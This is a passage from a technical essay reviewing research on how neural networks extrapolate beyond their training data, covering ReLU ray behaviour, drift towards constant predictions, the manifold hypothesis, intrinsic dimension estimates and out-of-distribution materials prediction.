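Along directions that varied in the training data, the behaviour of ReLU networks is well understood. These networks are piecewise linear, so their output along any straight line eventually becomes linear, but piecewise linearity alone doesn't determine how soon. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the slope of the output along any ray from the origin approaches a fixed value, and that the remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray.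 The fixed value depends on the training data and the direction of the ray.

The theorem covers infinitely wide networks with a single hidden layer, trained on squared error by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and found that just outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the output along each ray.

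These networks can therefore extrapolate correctly only if the true function is nearly straight along rays from the centre. In the experiments, they failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They did well on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which has kinks but is straight along every such ray.

Even for a linear function, successful extrapolation depends on which directions the training data cover. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough data, the network recovers the function everywhere if the training inputs come from a connected region that extends in every direction from the centre, such as a cube around it. In d dimensions, 2d examples are also enough if they consist of one point in each of d perpendicular directions and that point's mirror image across the centre. That is 2,000 examples for 1,000 dimensions,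 twice as many as linear regression needs, because the network can also express functions with a different slope on each side of the centre. When the researchers held one coordinate constant during training, or allowed some coordinates to take only positive values, the networks extrapolated badly. They compare such training data to photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

Networks can do better on nonlinear problems if their designers build in the nonlinear part. Graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points in a graph such as a road map, have found shortest paths on larger maps than those in their training data. At each step, the shortest distance to a point is the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the road connecting the two. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition, which extrapolates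 because it is linear.

### Drifting towards a constant

By contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that with images and text, networks' predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the one that would give the lowest average training error if the model ignored its input. For squared error, that is the average of the training answers. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, it is a probability of 10 per cent for each.

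Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with shifts such as blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in another country. They measured each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' predictions tended to be to the best constant. The trend held for several kinds of network and three measures of error. Some networks predicted a range of uncertainty as well as a value, and their ranges widened as the shift grew, so the trend isn't simply that all outputs shrink.

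The text result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers kept only product reviews that the model had classified wrongly, to make the shift larger. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would bring the predictions closer to the constant even if predictions did not generally drift towards it.

Kang and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the regression with 900 unexplored directions. A layer of a network responds strongly only to certain directions in the activations it receives, and the activations of training inputs mostly lie along those directions. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations that lie partly outside them, so less passes on to the next layer. This reduction accumulates over the later layers until the output depends mostly on the network's bias terms, constants added at each layer regardless of the input. In the networks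 they examined, the bias terms alone gave an output close to the best constant. For simplified deep networks, they proved that the output collapses if the activations in some layer fall outside a single narrow direction, but they did not prove that unfamiliar inputs generally have this effect.

Outputs do not always drift towards a constant. Adversarial images of digits produced larger activations than ordinary images did and pushed the outputs further from the constant. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces, a network that estimated age predicted higher ages, possibly because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. The rule it had learned still applied to the noisy images but gave the wrong answer. The object classifier that labelled a liver scan as a truck with complete confidence did not drift towards a constant either.

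A drift towards a constant can be useful if the constant is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for each action in a classification task. The reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. The model abstained more often as the images became noisier, although its training data included no noisy images, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

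### How both results can be true

The networks in Kang's proof have no bias terms before the output, and for these a short calculation reconciles the two results. Multiplying the input of such a ReLU network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The output therefore splits into two factors:

$$f(x) = \|x\| \cdot f\!\left(\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right),$$

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and x/‖x‖ is an input of length 1 in the same direction. Moving outwards along a ray changes only the first factor, so the output follows a straight line, as Xu and colleagues found. Changing the direction changes the second factor, which Kang and colleagues found to be small for unfamiliar inputs.

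Suppose training inputs have a length of 10 and typical outputs are 5 above or below the constant. A corrupted photograph, also of length 10 but in an unfamiliar direction, might give an output only 0.5 from the constant. Multiplying its pixel values by 100 would then put the output 50 from the constant, ten times the typical distance.

Realistic shifts mostly change the direction of the input vector. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph's vector of pixel values can't become 100 times longer, and Kang's proof assumes that no input is longer than 1. With a single input coordinate, there are only two directions, left and right, and the training data usually include both. This is probably why fitted curves in plots continue as straight lines beyond the training data rather than returning to the average.

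Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, reconcile the results partly by pointing to limits on the output. Classifiers turn their scores into probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Both matter, but they do not fully explain the drift. Kang and colleagues saw activations shrink similarly in networks without normalisation. And if a classifier's scores keep growing along a ray, one probability usually approaches 100 per cent, so the output ends up far from the cautious constant.

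Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one normalisation layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Without such a layer, some training sets make the average output grow without limit. In small experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with a normalisation layer soon levelled out, even when the true function was a straight line and continuing the trend was correct. The bound doesn't make predictions accurate, but it protects against extreme outputs, such as a dangerous voltage sent to a robot arm.

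### What extrapolation has to assume

Training data alone cannot determine how a function continues outside the range of the data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with a sine wave and a degree-nine polynomial approximation of it. Between −π and π the two never differ by more than about 0.007, so a little noise makes them indistinguishable. At 3π, however, the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796. As with the binary digits, the encoding of the input determines how a network continues the function.

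Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization and Its Implications for Length Generalization*, prove a similar result for directions that never varied in training. The model trains on inputs from a low-dimensional subspace and is then tested on inputs from a larger one. When adding numbers, for example, each extra digit adds a dimension, so a model that has only added three-digit numbers has no data on what a fourth digit does. They prove that all ways of extrapolating to the larger subspace have the same error when averaged over every function that agrees with the training data. To do better than chance, a method needs an inductive bias that suits the task.

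The theorem is stated for any measure of error, which is too strong. It holds if all wrong answers count equally, but it can fail for squared error. If the possible answers are 0, 1 and 2, always guessing 1 gives an average squared error of 2/3, while always guessing 0 gives 5/3. A guess in the middle is therefore better when nothing is known, which is a point in favour of drifting towards a constant. The main conclusion still stands, because guessing the middle does not help find the right function.

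Chen and colleagues illustrate a suitable bias with the function 4x₁ + 3x₂. If x₂ is always zero in training, the simplest fit is 4x₁, which ignores x₂. If the model can use its input only through the combination 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, however, it must multiply that combination by 5 to fit the training data, so it computes 4x₁ + 3x₂ everywhere. In the paper's version, the model can also use 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. The fit with the smallest weights is then 4x₁ again, so the bias no longer produces the correct function. Choosing a bias that rules out the wrong continuation requires knowing the ratio between the two coefficients in this example.

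Chen and colleagues prove that a network in which only the last layer learns, starting from zero, fails to generalise to the larger space whenever the true function depends on a coordinate that never varied in training. Such a network extrudes, like minimum-norm regression. This is harmless if the unexplored coordinates are irrelevant to the answer, which is usually true of a border that is black in every training photograph.

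A few examples from outside the subspace can make a large difference. Ord asks whether it matters that the training data don't vary at all in the new direction. Chen and colleagues partly answer this by citing Jelassi and colleagues, who found that including a tiny fraction of long sequences in training greatly improved performance on long ones. A model trained only on three-digit sums can fit the data while ignoring all later digits, but not if the data include a handful of five-digit sums.

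Extrapolation can come with a guarantee when all directions vary in training and the true function is smooth enough. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) bounds a model's error in a larger box when the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in every coordinate. Earlier bounds mostly add a penalty for the distance between the training and test inputs, which more data cannot remove. The new bound instead multiplies the error on the training distribution by a factor. This works because the paper chooses a class of models in which any two that nearly agree on the training distribution can't differ much more in the larger box. If the factor is 10, two models that typically differ by 0.001 in training differ by at most 0.01 anywhere in the larger box. The error outside the training range therefore falls towards zero as data accumulate, apart from an effect of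 noise.

This relies on the strong assumption that the true function is holomorphic, which means that it extends smoothly to complex numbers and that a power series describes it around every point. How far it must extend depends on how far one wants to extrapolate and how fast the error should fall. For an error that falls roughly as 1/m with m examples, the formula in *Into the Danger Zone* implies that doubling the range of one coordinate requires the function to be holomorphic out to about 52 times the training range, while extending it by 10 per cent requires about 3.8 times. If several coordinates matter, the function must be even smoother in each.

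Adcock and colleagues describe a "blessing of high dimensionality". If the function is smoother in each successive coordinate, the box of inputs to which one extrapolates can extend further in the later coordinates. Extrapolating to a moderately larger box also need not slow the rate at which the error falls, whereas in one dimension it turns an exponential rate into a much slower one. But this is partly because the error already falls slowly in many dimensions. The guarantee is also loose, because its logarithmic factor reduces a million examples to the equivalent of about 27. It applies to polynomials and to specially constructed networks that imitate them, not to networks that people normally train. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge this limit and that the smoothness assumption is strong. In their experiments, though, ordinary networks also improved on distant inputs as training data increased,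 both for a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and for fluid flow.

### Whether the model must match the true mechanism

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its internal representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This requires an architecture that can express the true function exactly, and training data that single out that function from the others the architecture can express.

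The basic evidence comes from small networks trained on x² between −3 and 3 with three activation functions. As in the sine-wave experiments, the ReLU network continued in a straight line, and the network with the S-shaped sigmoid activation levelled out. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, is flat on one side and rises on the other, but the GELU network rose on both sides because it contained units facing each way. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. By contrast, a ReLU network trained on the absolute value |x| extrapolated with almost no error, because |x| consists of two straight pieces and the training range included the kink. A network trained on three teeth of a 50-tooth sawtooth would miss the other 47, even though it could express the whole function.

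This is a good account of when a network can be right arbitrarily far from its data, but it is too strong as a condition for generalising at all. The theorems of Adcock and colleagues cover functions that no polynomial matches exactly. Given enough data with little noise, fitted polynomials still come as close as one likes to these functions in the larger box. As Rocha and colleagues could point out, such a model is never exactly right and its errors grow further out, but most uses only require the error to be small over a limited range.

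They also argue that drifting towards a constant is the same failure as extrapolating in a straight line without limit, since the model computes the true function in neither case. They consider the constant more dangerous in some respects because it looks plausible. This worry is reasonable for a system that reports a single number, but less convincing for Kang's reward model, whose constant answer was to abstain.

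### What is left of the fourth premise

A function does continue according to its own formula beyond the training data, but for a network that formula depends on the training method and the direction in which inputs move away from the data. In directions in which the training data doesn't vary, minimum-norm regression has zero weights and Melamed's networks have random ones, though both can fit the same data. Even for a single trained network, we can't predict from its use of ReLU alone whether an unfamiliar photograph will produce an extreme output or an average one.

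Whether networks are usually wrong beyond their training data depends on the region. Image classifiers label most test photographs correctly, although nearly all of these photographs lie outside the convex hull of the training data. The claim that networks are usually wrong is largely true far along a ray when the true function curves, and in directions in which the training data never varied when the answer depends on those directions. Between these extremes, accuracy depends on how well the network's inductive bias suits the task, which can be judged only roughly from distance to the training data.

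## Whether learned representations restore the low-dimensional picture

The strongest defence of the curve-fitting picture is that it holds for learned representations, even though it fails for raw pixels. Photographs occupy a tiny, structured part of the space of all possible pixel values, and a network turns each one into a learned representation, a list of internal activations. If similar inputs have similar representations, and those representations can be described with few dimensions, new inputs could again lie between training inputs and have near neighbours with the right answer.

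### The crumpled paper ball

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, if a camera circles a statue at a fixed height, the camera's angle determines every pixel value in each photograph. There may be millions of these values, but the photographs lie on a closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of one. For ordinary photographs, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists the object's pose, the lighting and the scene's composition among the variables that determine the image.

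If the manifold hypothesis is true, it removes much of the curse of dimensionality, as in Kpotufe's result on averaging neighbours. In *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds*, Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues derive bounds that do not depend on the ambient dimension. The bounds assume that data lie on a manifold, so they are not evidence for the hypothesis.

The best-known version is François Chollet's. In *The limitations of deep learning*, published on the Keras Blog in 2017, he compared a network to a person smoothing out a crumpled ball of paper. The sheet is the manifold of the input data, and each layer of the network is one movement of the hands. Two spots that touch in the ball may be far apart on the sheet, and smoothing separates them. Chollet argued that because the transformation is continuous and learned from examples, it works only close to a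 dense set of examples. He called this "local generalization" and contrasted it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can handle situations unlike any they have met.

The third edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), still describes deep learning models as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets" that generalise "via interpolation on a manifold". A classifier of cats and dogs can classify pictures taken from a new camera angle because the angles in its training pictures vary. But a model trained on ImageNet labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard, since its training data had no such sofas. In its summary of an earlier chapter, *Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher Manning concludes that generalisation depends more on dense coverage of the manifold than on clever models.

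This is a more defensible form of Claim A, that networks only interpolate, because it specifies a region other than the convex hull. Some of the limits Chollet inferred from it have not held. In 2017 he wrote that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into a working codebase, which language models now do routinely. The 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python* relies instead on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles Chollet designed to be unfamiliar. Making language models about 50,000 times larger raised their scores on it only from 0 to around 10 per cent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with more computation. Chollet attributes this to "test-time adaptation", in which a system searches for solutions or continues training while it works on a problem. So his claim about interpolation applies to a network with fixed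 parameters that maps an input directly to an output, and much less to a system that uses such a network many times in a search.

### How many dimensions data have

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbours. If points fill a d-dimensional surface evenly, the number within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to $r^d$. The probability that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than x times as far away as its nearest is then $x^{-d}$. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for about half the points on a curve, but for only about one in a million in 20 dimensions. A common method, TwoNN, finds the value of d that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

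Whether learned representations look low-dimensional depends on the scale at which their dimension is measured. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) gives the example of a flat sheet of points in three dimensions with a little noise added. At distances smaller than the noise, the points seem to fill three dimensions, while at larger distances the two-dimensional sheet becomes visible. Doimo therefore developed an estimator that also uses more distant neighbours.

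In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that a layer cannot increase the intrinsic dimension of its input if it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, as almost every standard layer does. Many researchers had reported that the intrinsic dimension of a network's representations rises over the early layers and falls over the later ones, and had interpreted the rise as a sign of how the network forms abstractions. The proof implies that this rise cannot be real. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the usual estimators greatly underestimate high intrinsic dimensions, and that the reported rise still contradicts the proof if each class of images lies on its own manifold, as evidence from image datasets suggests.

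An estimate of the data's dimension can rise even when the dimension itself does not. If points lie about 0.1 apart on a ribbon 0.01 wide, the ribbon looks like a curve. If a layer then makes the ribbon 100 times wider, it looks like a surface, although it had two dimensions before the change as well. For generalisation, the apparent dimension at the spacing of the training data may matter more than the true one, because a method that relies on neighbours cannot detect variation much finer than the gaps between them. The estimates may therefore still be useful for studying generalisation, but they are not counts of the variables that produced the data.

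### Interpolation in a compressed representation

Balestriero and colleagues tested learned representations and found that almost no ImageNet test images were inside the hull when they used 30 coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) that a network's activations are the wrong coordinates for this test.

The paper illustrates this with two artificial neurons that respond to a position s on a line, each most strongly at its own preferred position. Suppose their responses are

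$$a_1 = e^{-s^2/2}, \qquad a_2 = e^{-(s-1)^2/2},$$

and the training positions are 0 and 1. A new position of 0.5 is clearly between them. But the training activations are (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1), while the new ones are (0.88, 0.88). Every weighted average of the training activations adds up to about 1.61, and the new ones add up to 1.76, so the new point is outside the hull. More training positions between 0 and 1 would not help unless one of them were exactly 0.5, because the activations follow an arc that always bends the same way, like part of a circle.

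To look for better coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the 128 activations of the last layer before the decision. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to reconstruct these activations after passing them through a bottleneck of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. He fed the reconstructed activations into the classifier's unchanged last step. If accuracy stayed the same, the bottleneck had kept everything the decision needed. On artificial data with a known intrinsic dimension, accuracy recovered fully once the bottleneck reached that dimension.

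For the image classifiers, 8 dimensions were enough, and sometimes 4. More accurate networks needed fewer dimensions. With 8 or fewer, almost all test images were inside the hull of the training images, and Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks do interpolate.

With 16 dimensions, only about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare images inside and outside it, which Balestriero and colleagues had not done. In both groups, test images close to a training image were more likely to get the correct label. When Bonnasse-Gahot used both distance and hull membership to predict accuracy, distance contributed most, and the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across datasets and networks. The one partial exception was a set of simple networks that did poorly on CIFAR-10, for which some measures of distance gave a different pattern. The result supports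 the premise that nearness predicts the answer, but gives little reason to care whether an input is inside the hull.

The evidence comes from two small datasets and small networks, with at most three convolutional blocks. The low dimension is also not very surprising, because both datasets have ten classes and the test checks only whether compression preserves the final label. Even two dimensions have room for ten separate clusters arranged in a circle. The 4 to 8 dimensions therefore describe how much information the classifier needs at its last step, and photographs themselves may vary in many more ways. A network that has to distinguish thousands of classes, or write text, would probably need more dimensions.

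Compression can also make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. An autoencoder assigns every input a position in its few dimensions, even inputs that are not on the manifold. The liver scan that an object classifier confidently labelled as a truck could therefore be placed among images of trucks and count as interpolation. To rule this out, one would also have to check how much of the input's original activation the compression discarded.

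Balestriero and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, but they also found most test images inside the hull when they used only 10 coordinates. The two papers therefore differ mainly over how many dimensions to count.

### Coordinates chosen afterwards

The two-neuron example supports Bonnasse-Gahot's point, but it also exposes a weakness in the defence. The same new input is inside the hull when we describe it by its position and outside when we describe it by two activations. Rotating, shifting or evenly stretching the coordinates never has this effect, because for any such change $f(x) = Ax + b$,

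$$f\left(\sum_i \lambda_i x_i\right) = \sum_i \lambda_i f(x_i) \quad \text{when} \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,$$

so a weighted average remains a weighted average. A curved change of coordinates, such as a network layer followed by its activation function, generally breaks this equality.

In one dimension, a continuous, reversible change of coordinate can stretch, squeeze or reverse the line, but it cannot change which points lie between which others. In two or more dimensions, a smooth, reversible change of coordinates can move any finite set of distinct points into any other arrangement of the same number of distinct points. One set of coordinates can therefore put every test input inside the convex hull of the training data, while another can put all the inputs on a sphere, which leaves every test input outside the hull.

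Anyone who chooses the coordinates after seeing the test inputs can make "networks interpolate" true of any network, including one that fails on every test input. The claim is testable only if the coordinates are fixed beforehand. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder meets this condition because it learned only from training images. The test images could have fallen outside the hull, and with 16 dimensions half of them did. But his conclusion that networks interpolate depends on preferring the smallest bottleneck that preserves accuracy.

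The manifold hypothesis has the same weakness. Some smooth curve passes through every point in any finite dataset, so finding a low-dimensional surface that fits the data is not evidence for the hypothesis. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) points out that mathematical tests of the hypothesis therefore limit the surface in advance. For example, a test by Fefferman and colleagues limits the surface's volume and requires a minimum "reach", which prevents it from bending too sharply or almost touching itself. Chollet's phrase "interpolation on a manifold" does not specify any such limits.

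One remedy is to use properties that do not depend on the coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* distinguishes these from coordinate-dependent properties in learned representations. For example, we could define a point as between two others if it lies on the shortest path between them along the surface. A new point on a circle is then between its two neighbours, as we would expect. But this definition still requires choosing how to measure length. A path that is short in pixel values may be long in activations, and the nearest training images can differ between the two measures.

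A more practical test is to fix a representation and a measure of distance, then check whether the model makes larger errors on inputs that are far from the training data. If it does, there is some reason to trust the choice. A study of materials ran a similar test on a large scale.

### Materials with elements missing from the training data

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) created more than 700 tasks that look like extrapolation. For each task, they removed a whole group of materials from the training data, such as everything containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and tested models on that group. They mainly tested predictions of formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions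 and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average.

Most of these tasks were easy. When Li and colleagues left out one element at a time from a database of 146,000 materials, the best model, a graph neural network called ALIGNN, achieved an R² above 0.95 in 85 per cent of tasks. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68 per cent. Most of the failures occurred when the element left out was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen.

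To find out why, they projected each model's representation of the materials onto a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training data covered the position of each test material. The results differed greatly between elements:

| Materials left out of training | Share in well-covered regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | 76% | Much lower R² outside these regions |
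| With five or more elements | 92% | Error lower than on ordinary test data |
| Containing oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside |

Li and colleagues conclude that most of the tasks test interpolation, and that a group missing from the training data can still lie in a region the training data cover. This supports Chollet's version of the old picture, which replaces the convex hull with coverage of a learned space.

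The effect of more training data also fits. For materials with five or more elements, predictions improved steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine, predictions were already poor and got worse as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 examples. For hydrogen, the error increased fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials, none of which contained hydrogen. As the extra data improved the models' predictions for other materials, it also strengthened their tendency to overestimate the energies of hydrogen compounds.

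The study gives only limited evidence about networks in general, for two reasons. First, "well covered" means dense on a flattened map, and such maps can make points look surrounded when they are not, as happened with the corners of an eight-dimensional cube. The map does separate good predictions from bad ones, but Li and colleagues note that density and error are imperfectly related. Second, much of the success came from coordinates that people had chosen. The better models are given each element's properties, such as its electronegativity and place in the periodic table, so an element missing from training can still fall between elements that are present. A language model that received the elements as words did worst on most of the tasks with a missing element, although it did well on ordinary test data.

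The predictions still had some use outside the covered region. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were systematically too high, but their correlation with the true values was 0.9, which is enough to rank candidate materials.

A model can also go beyond its training data by predicting output values outside the range it was trained on, which is harder. Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, agree that predicting for new kinds of material often reduces to interpolation in the representation, but they tested the harder case. They trained models on materials with ordinary property values and tested them on those with values in the top 5 per cent, which matter most in a search for exceptional materials. Standard models rarely predicted anything above the highest value in their training data.

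Their own method starts from a known material and predicts the effect of the difference between that material and the new one. For example, to estimate the stiffness of a compound of boron, rhenium and uranium, the method used a known compound and a difference resembling one between two training materials. This difference was within the range of the training data even though the new material was outside it. On one standard dataset, the method's average error in stiffness was 47 gigapascals, compared with 59 for the best competing method, though it was no better on a few other properties. The method works to the extent that similar changes in composition have similar effects, so the useful coordinates again depend on knowledge of chemistry.

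### Curves inside language models

For language models, much of the evidence for low-dimensional structure concerns single concepts. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, collects dozens of examples. Language models represent the months of the year as a loop, with December next to January, and years of history as a smooth curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined how a language model breaks lines of text. The model represents a count as a position along a one-dimensional curve that ripples through a subspace with several dimensions.

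Goodfire also tested whether a network uses such a curve, in a small model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The model's representations of different car positions formed a curve. When the researchers moved the representation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to an unrelated place where the line crossed the curve again.

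This is good evidence for low-dimensional structure, but it also suggests that networks don't flatten the manifold completely. On a flat sheet, every point on the straight line between two valid points is valid. In Goodfire's model, averages of valid representations were often meaningless, so points inside the hull could be worse than points outside it, much as blends of training photographs were hard to classify. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found very little curvature between neighbouring points in several language models, but a manifold can look flat up close and still bend a lot over longer distances, as the Earth's surface does.

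Estimates for whole passages of text are harder to interpret. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that the internal states of language models while reasoning have an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25, regardless of subject matter or model size. Such estimators have a known bias, so the true number could be much higher. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimated dimension rises suspiciously over the early layers of three language models, as it does in image classifiers. This contradicts their theorem less directly in language models, because the dimension is usually measured only at the last position in a text. That position gathers information from all the earlier ones, so its representation can gain dimensions that were previously elsewhere in the text.

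### Words that do not lie on a smooth surface

The main evidence against the manifold hypothesis for language comes from the first step of a language model, which replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a list of numbers. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested these lists in four older open models. They built a new test because Fefferman and colleagues' test does not give the values of constants needed to use it.

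The test counts how many tokens lie within distance r of a given token. On a manifold, plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r gives a straight line whose slope is the dimension. A sudden change of slope means that the dimension changes near that token, or that the surface bends too sharply for the test. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure, in which the slope may fall but not rise as r grows.

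They found tokens that violate the manifold hypothesis in all four models, and tokens that violate the looser structure in three. Some of the latter, such as "affect" and "monitor", have several meanings or grammatical roles, which suggests that a word with two unrelated meanings may sit where two surfaces meet. Estimates of dimension also varied widely within each model. At short distances in Mistral 7B, a quarter of tokens had an estimated dimension of 9 or less, and a quarter had 220 or more.

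Only 33 to 68 tokens per model failed the manifold test, out of 32,000 to 50,000. That is roughly 1 in 1,000, the rate of false alarms one would expect if the significance level of 0.001 applied to each token separately. But chance cannot explain all the failures, since the strongest violation in each model had a probability below one in a million even after Robinson and colleagues allowed for the number of tests. They also stress that passing the test does not show that the other tokens lie on a manifold.

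A single irregular point refutes the hypothesis as mathematicians state it, but barely weakens the idea that most inputs have informative neighbours. The vocabulary is also finite, and a finite set of points has an intrinsic dimension of zero in the strict sense, so any surface through the tokens is an idealisation. Whether the irregularities affect what a model writes is more important. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, they can persist into the output of a typical transformer, and predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers. They leave testing this prediction to future experiments.

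These findings are compatible with Goodfire's. They are about the table of tokens that a model starts with, while Goodfire's are about loops and curves in the activations that later layers compute from whole passages. A model can turn an irregular vocabulary into a smooth curve for the months. But neither set of findings supports the simplest form of the defence, in which all inputs to a language model lie on one smooth low-dimensional surface.

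### Low-dimensional features instead of low-dimensional inputs

A text usually involves many concepts. Suppose it has 20 independent features, each with ten possible values. Every feature may lie on a simple curve, but there are 10²⁰ combinations, so a new text will almost never match a training example on all 20. If the network processes each feature separately, the training data need to cover only 200 values, or 19,000 pairs of values if features interact in pairs. The low-dimensional picture could then hold for each feature but not for the whole input.

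Dmitry Vaintrob develops a similar idea in *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, a short forum post. Vaintrob wants to explain why linear regression reproduces so much of the behaviour of neural networks, including double descent, even though networks are not linear. The explanation rests on four assumptions:

1. A network's internal activity splits, at least locally, into many features in separate low-dimensional subspaces, and later steps process these features independently or in small groups.
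2. Within each subspace, the data are roughly smooth.
3. The correct output is roughly a linear function of the data over short distances.
4. Many changes to the network's parameters noticeably affect only a small group of similar data points.

If all four assumptions hold, a typical change during training fits a nearly linear function to a cluster of nearby points in a few dimensions, which is linear regression. A language model learning to complete "Barack" with "Obama" is an example of such local learning. The fourth assumption comes from picturing a ReLU network as the maximum of many linear functions. Shifting one function changes the output only where that function is the largest.

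Vaintrob considers the first assumption essential because the others make no sense without it. Distances would otherwise concentrate inside the network too, leaving no clusters of nearby points to learn from. It would be enough for the data to form clusters in some low-dimensional description at some layer, even if the features were not exactly linear.

Vaintrob calls the model a "hot take" and is not confident that it is correct. It makes no sharp prediction yet, and suggests only that a network should resemble a collection of linear regressions at different levels of detail. One commenter objected that data with a hierarchical structure, such as a mixture of several bell curves, do not reduce to linear regression. Vaintrob also expects some learning, such as learning the rules of logic, to be more diffuse. This exception is important because a rule that applies everywhere would let a network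 succeed far from its examples. The evidence from Goodfire supports the first two assumptions for some concepts, but no one has shown that they cover most of what a large model learns.

Freeborn thinks both sides of the dispute about interpolation are probably right, one about the hull and the other about the manifold. He adds that networks unfold the manifold until straight-line interpolation is good enough, and that they are probably poor at extrapolating beyond it. The two claims are geometrically compatible, as the circle shows. But the claim about the hull rests on settled calculations, while the claim about the manifold depends on which surface one means and how one measures distance along it. The unfolding is also incomplete in the cases Goodfire examined, where following straight lines made the model produce nonsense.

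The most defensible version of the claim is weaker than Chollet's or Freeborn's. When distance is measured in a representation fixed in advance, errors tend to be larger on inputs far from the training data, as Bonnasse-Gahot found for digits and Li and colleagues found for materials. This keeps the premise about near neighbours but makes the choice of representation part of the explanation. Nearness among learned activations predicts the answer only if training has placed inputs with similar answers close together, and the manifold hypothesis alone does not explain why training does so.

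## What selects one fitted function among many

Infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of training points. A network's output at a new input depends on which of these functions training selects.

### What the data leave open

Suppose the answer to every input is 0 or 1. For each function that fits the training data and gives 1 at a new input, another function gives 0 there and agrees with it everywhere else. If all functions are equally likely, any prediction at a new input is therefore right half the time, whatever the method. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. It applies both between and beyond the training points, in any number of dimensions, so even fitting a curve to points on a page relies on a preference for some functions over others.

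The no free lunch theorem assumes that all functions are equally likely. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems are nothing like that. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If each label in a list is 0 or 1 at random, the chance that any program at least 30 bits shorter than the list can reproduce it is below 1 in 500 million. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image datasets and of tables from several fields, and showed that these labels compress far better than random ones.

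Networks seem to share this preference for simple patterns. When Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data into "images", networks designed for photographs still learned them well enough to give mathematical guarantees of better-than-chance performance. Untrained language models with randomly initialised parameters also favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones. This preference explains how one method can work on many problems, but it doesn't let us predict which problems will be easy, partly because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

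### The parts of a function that a kernel learns

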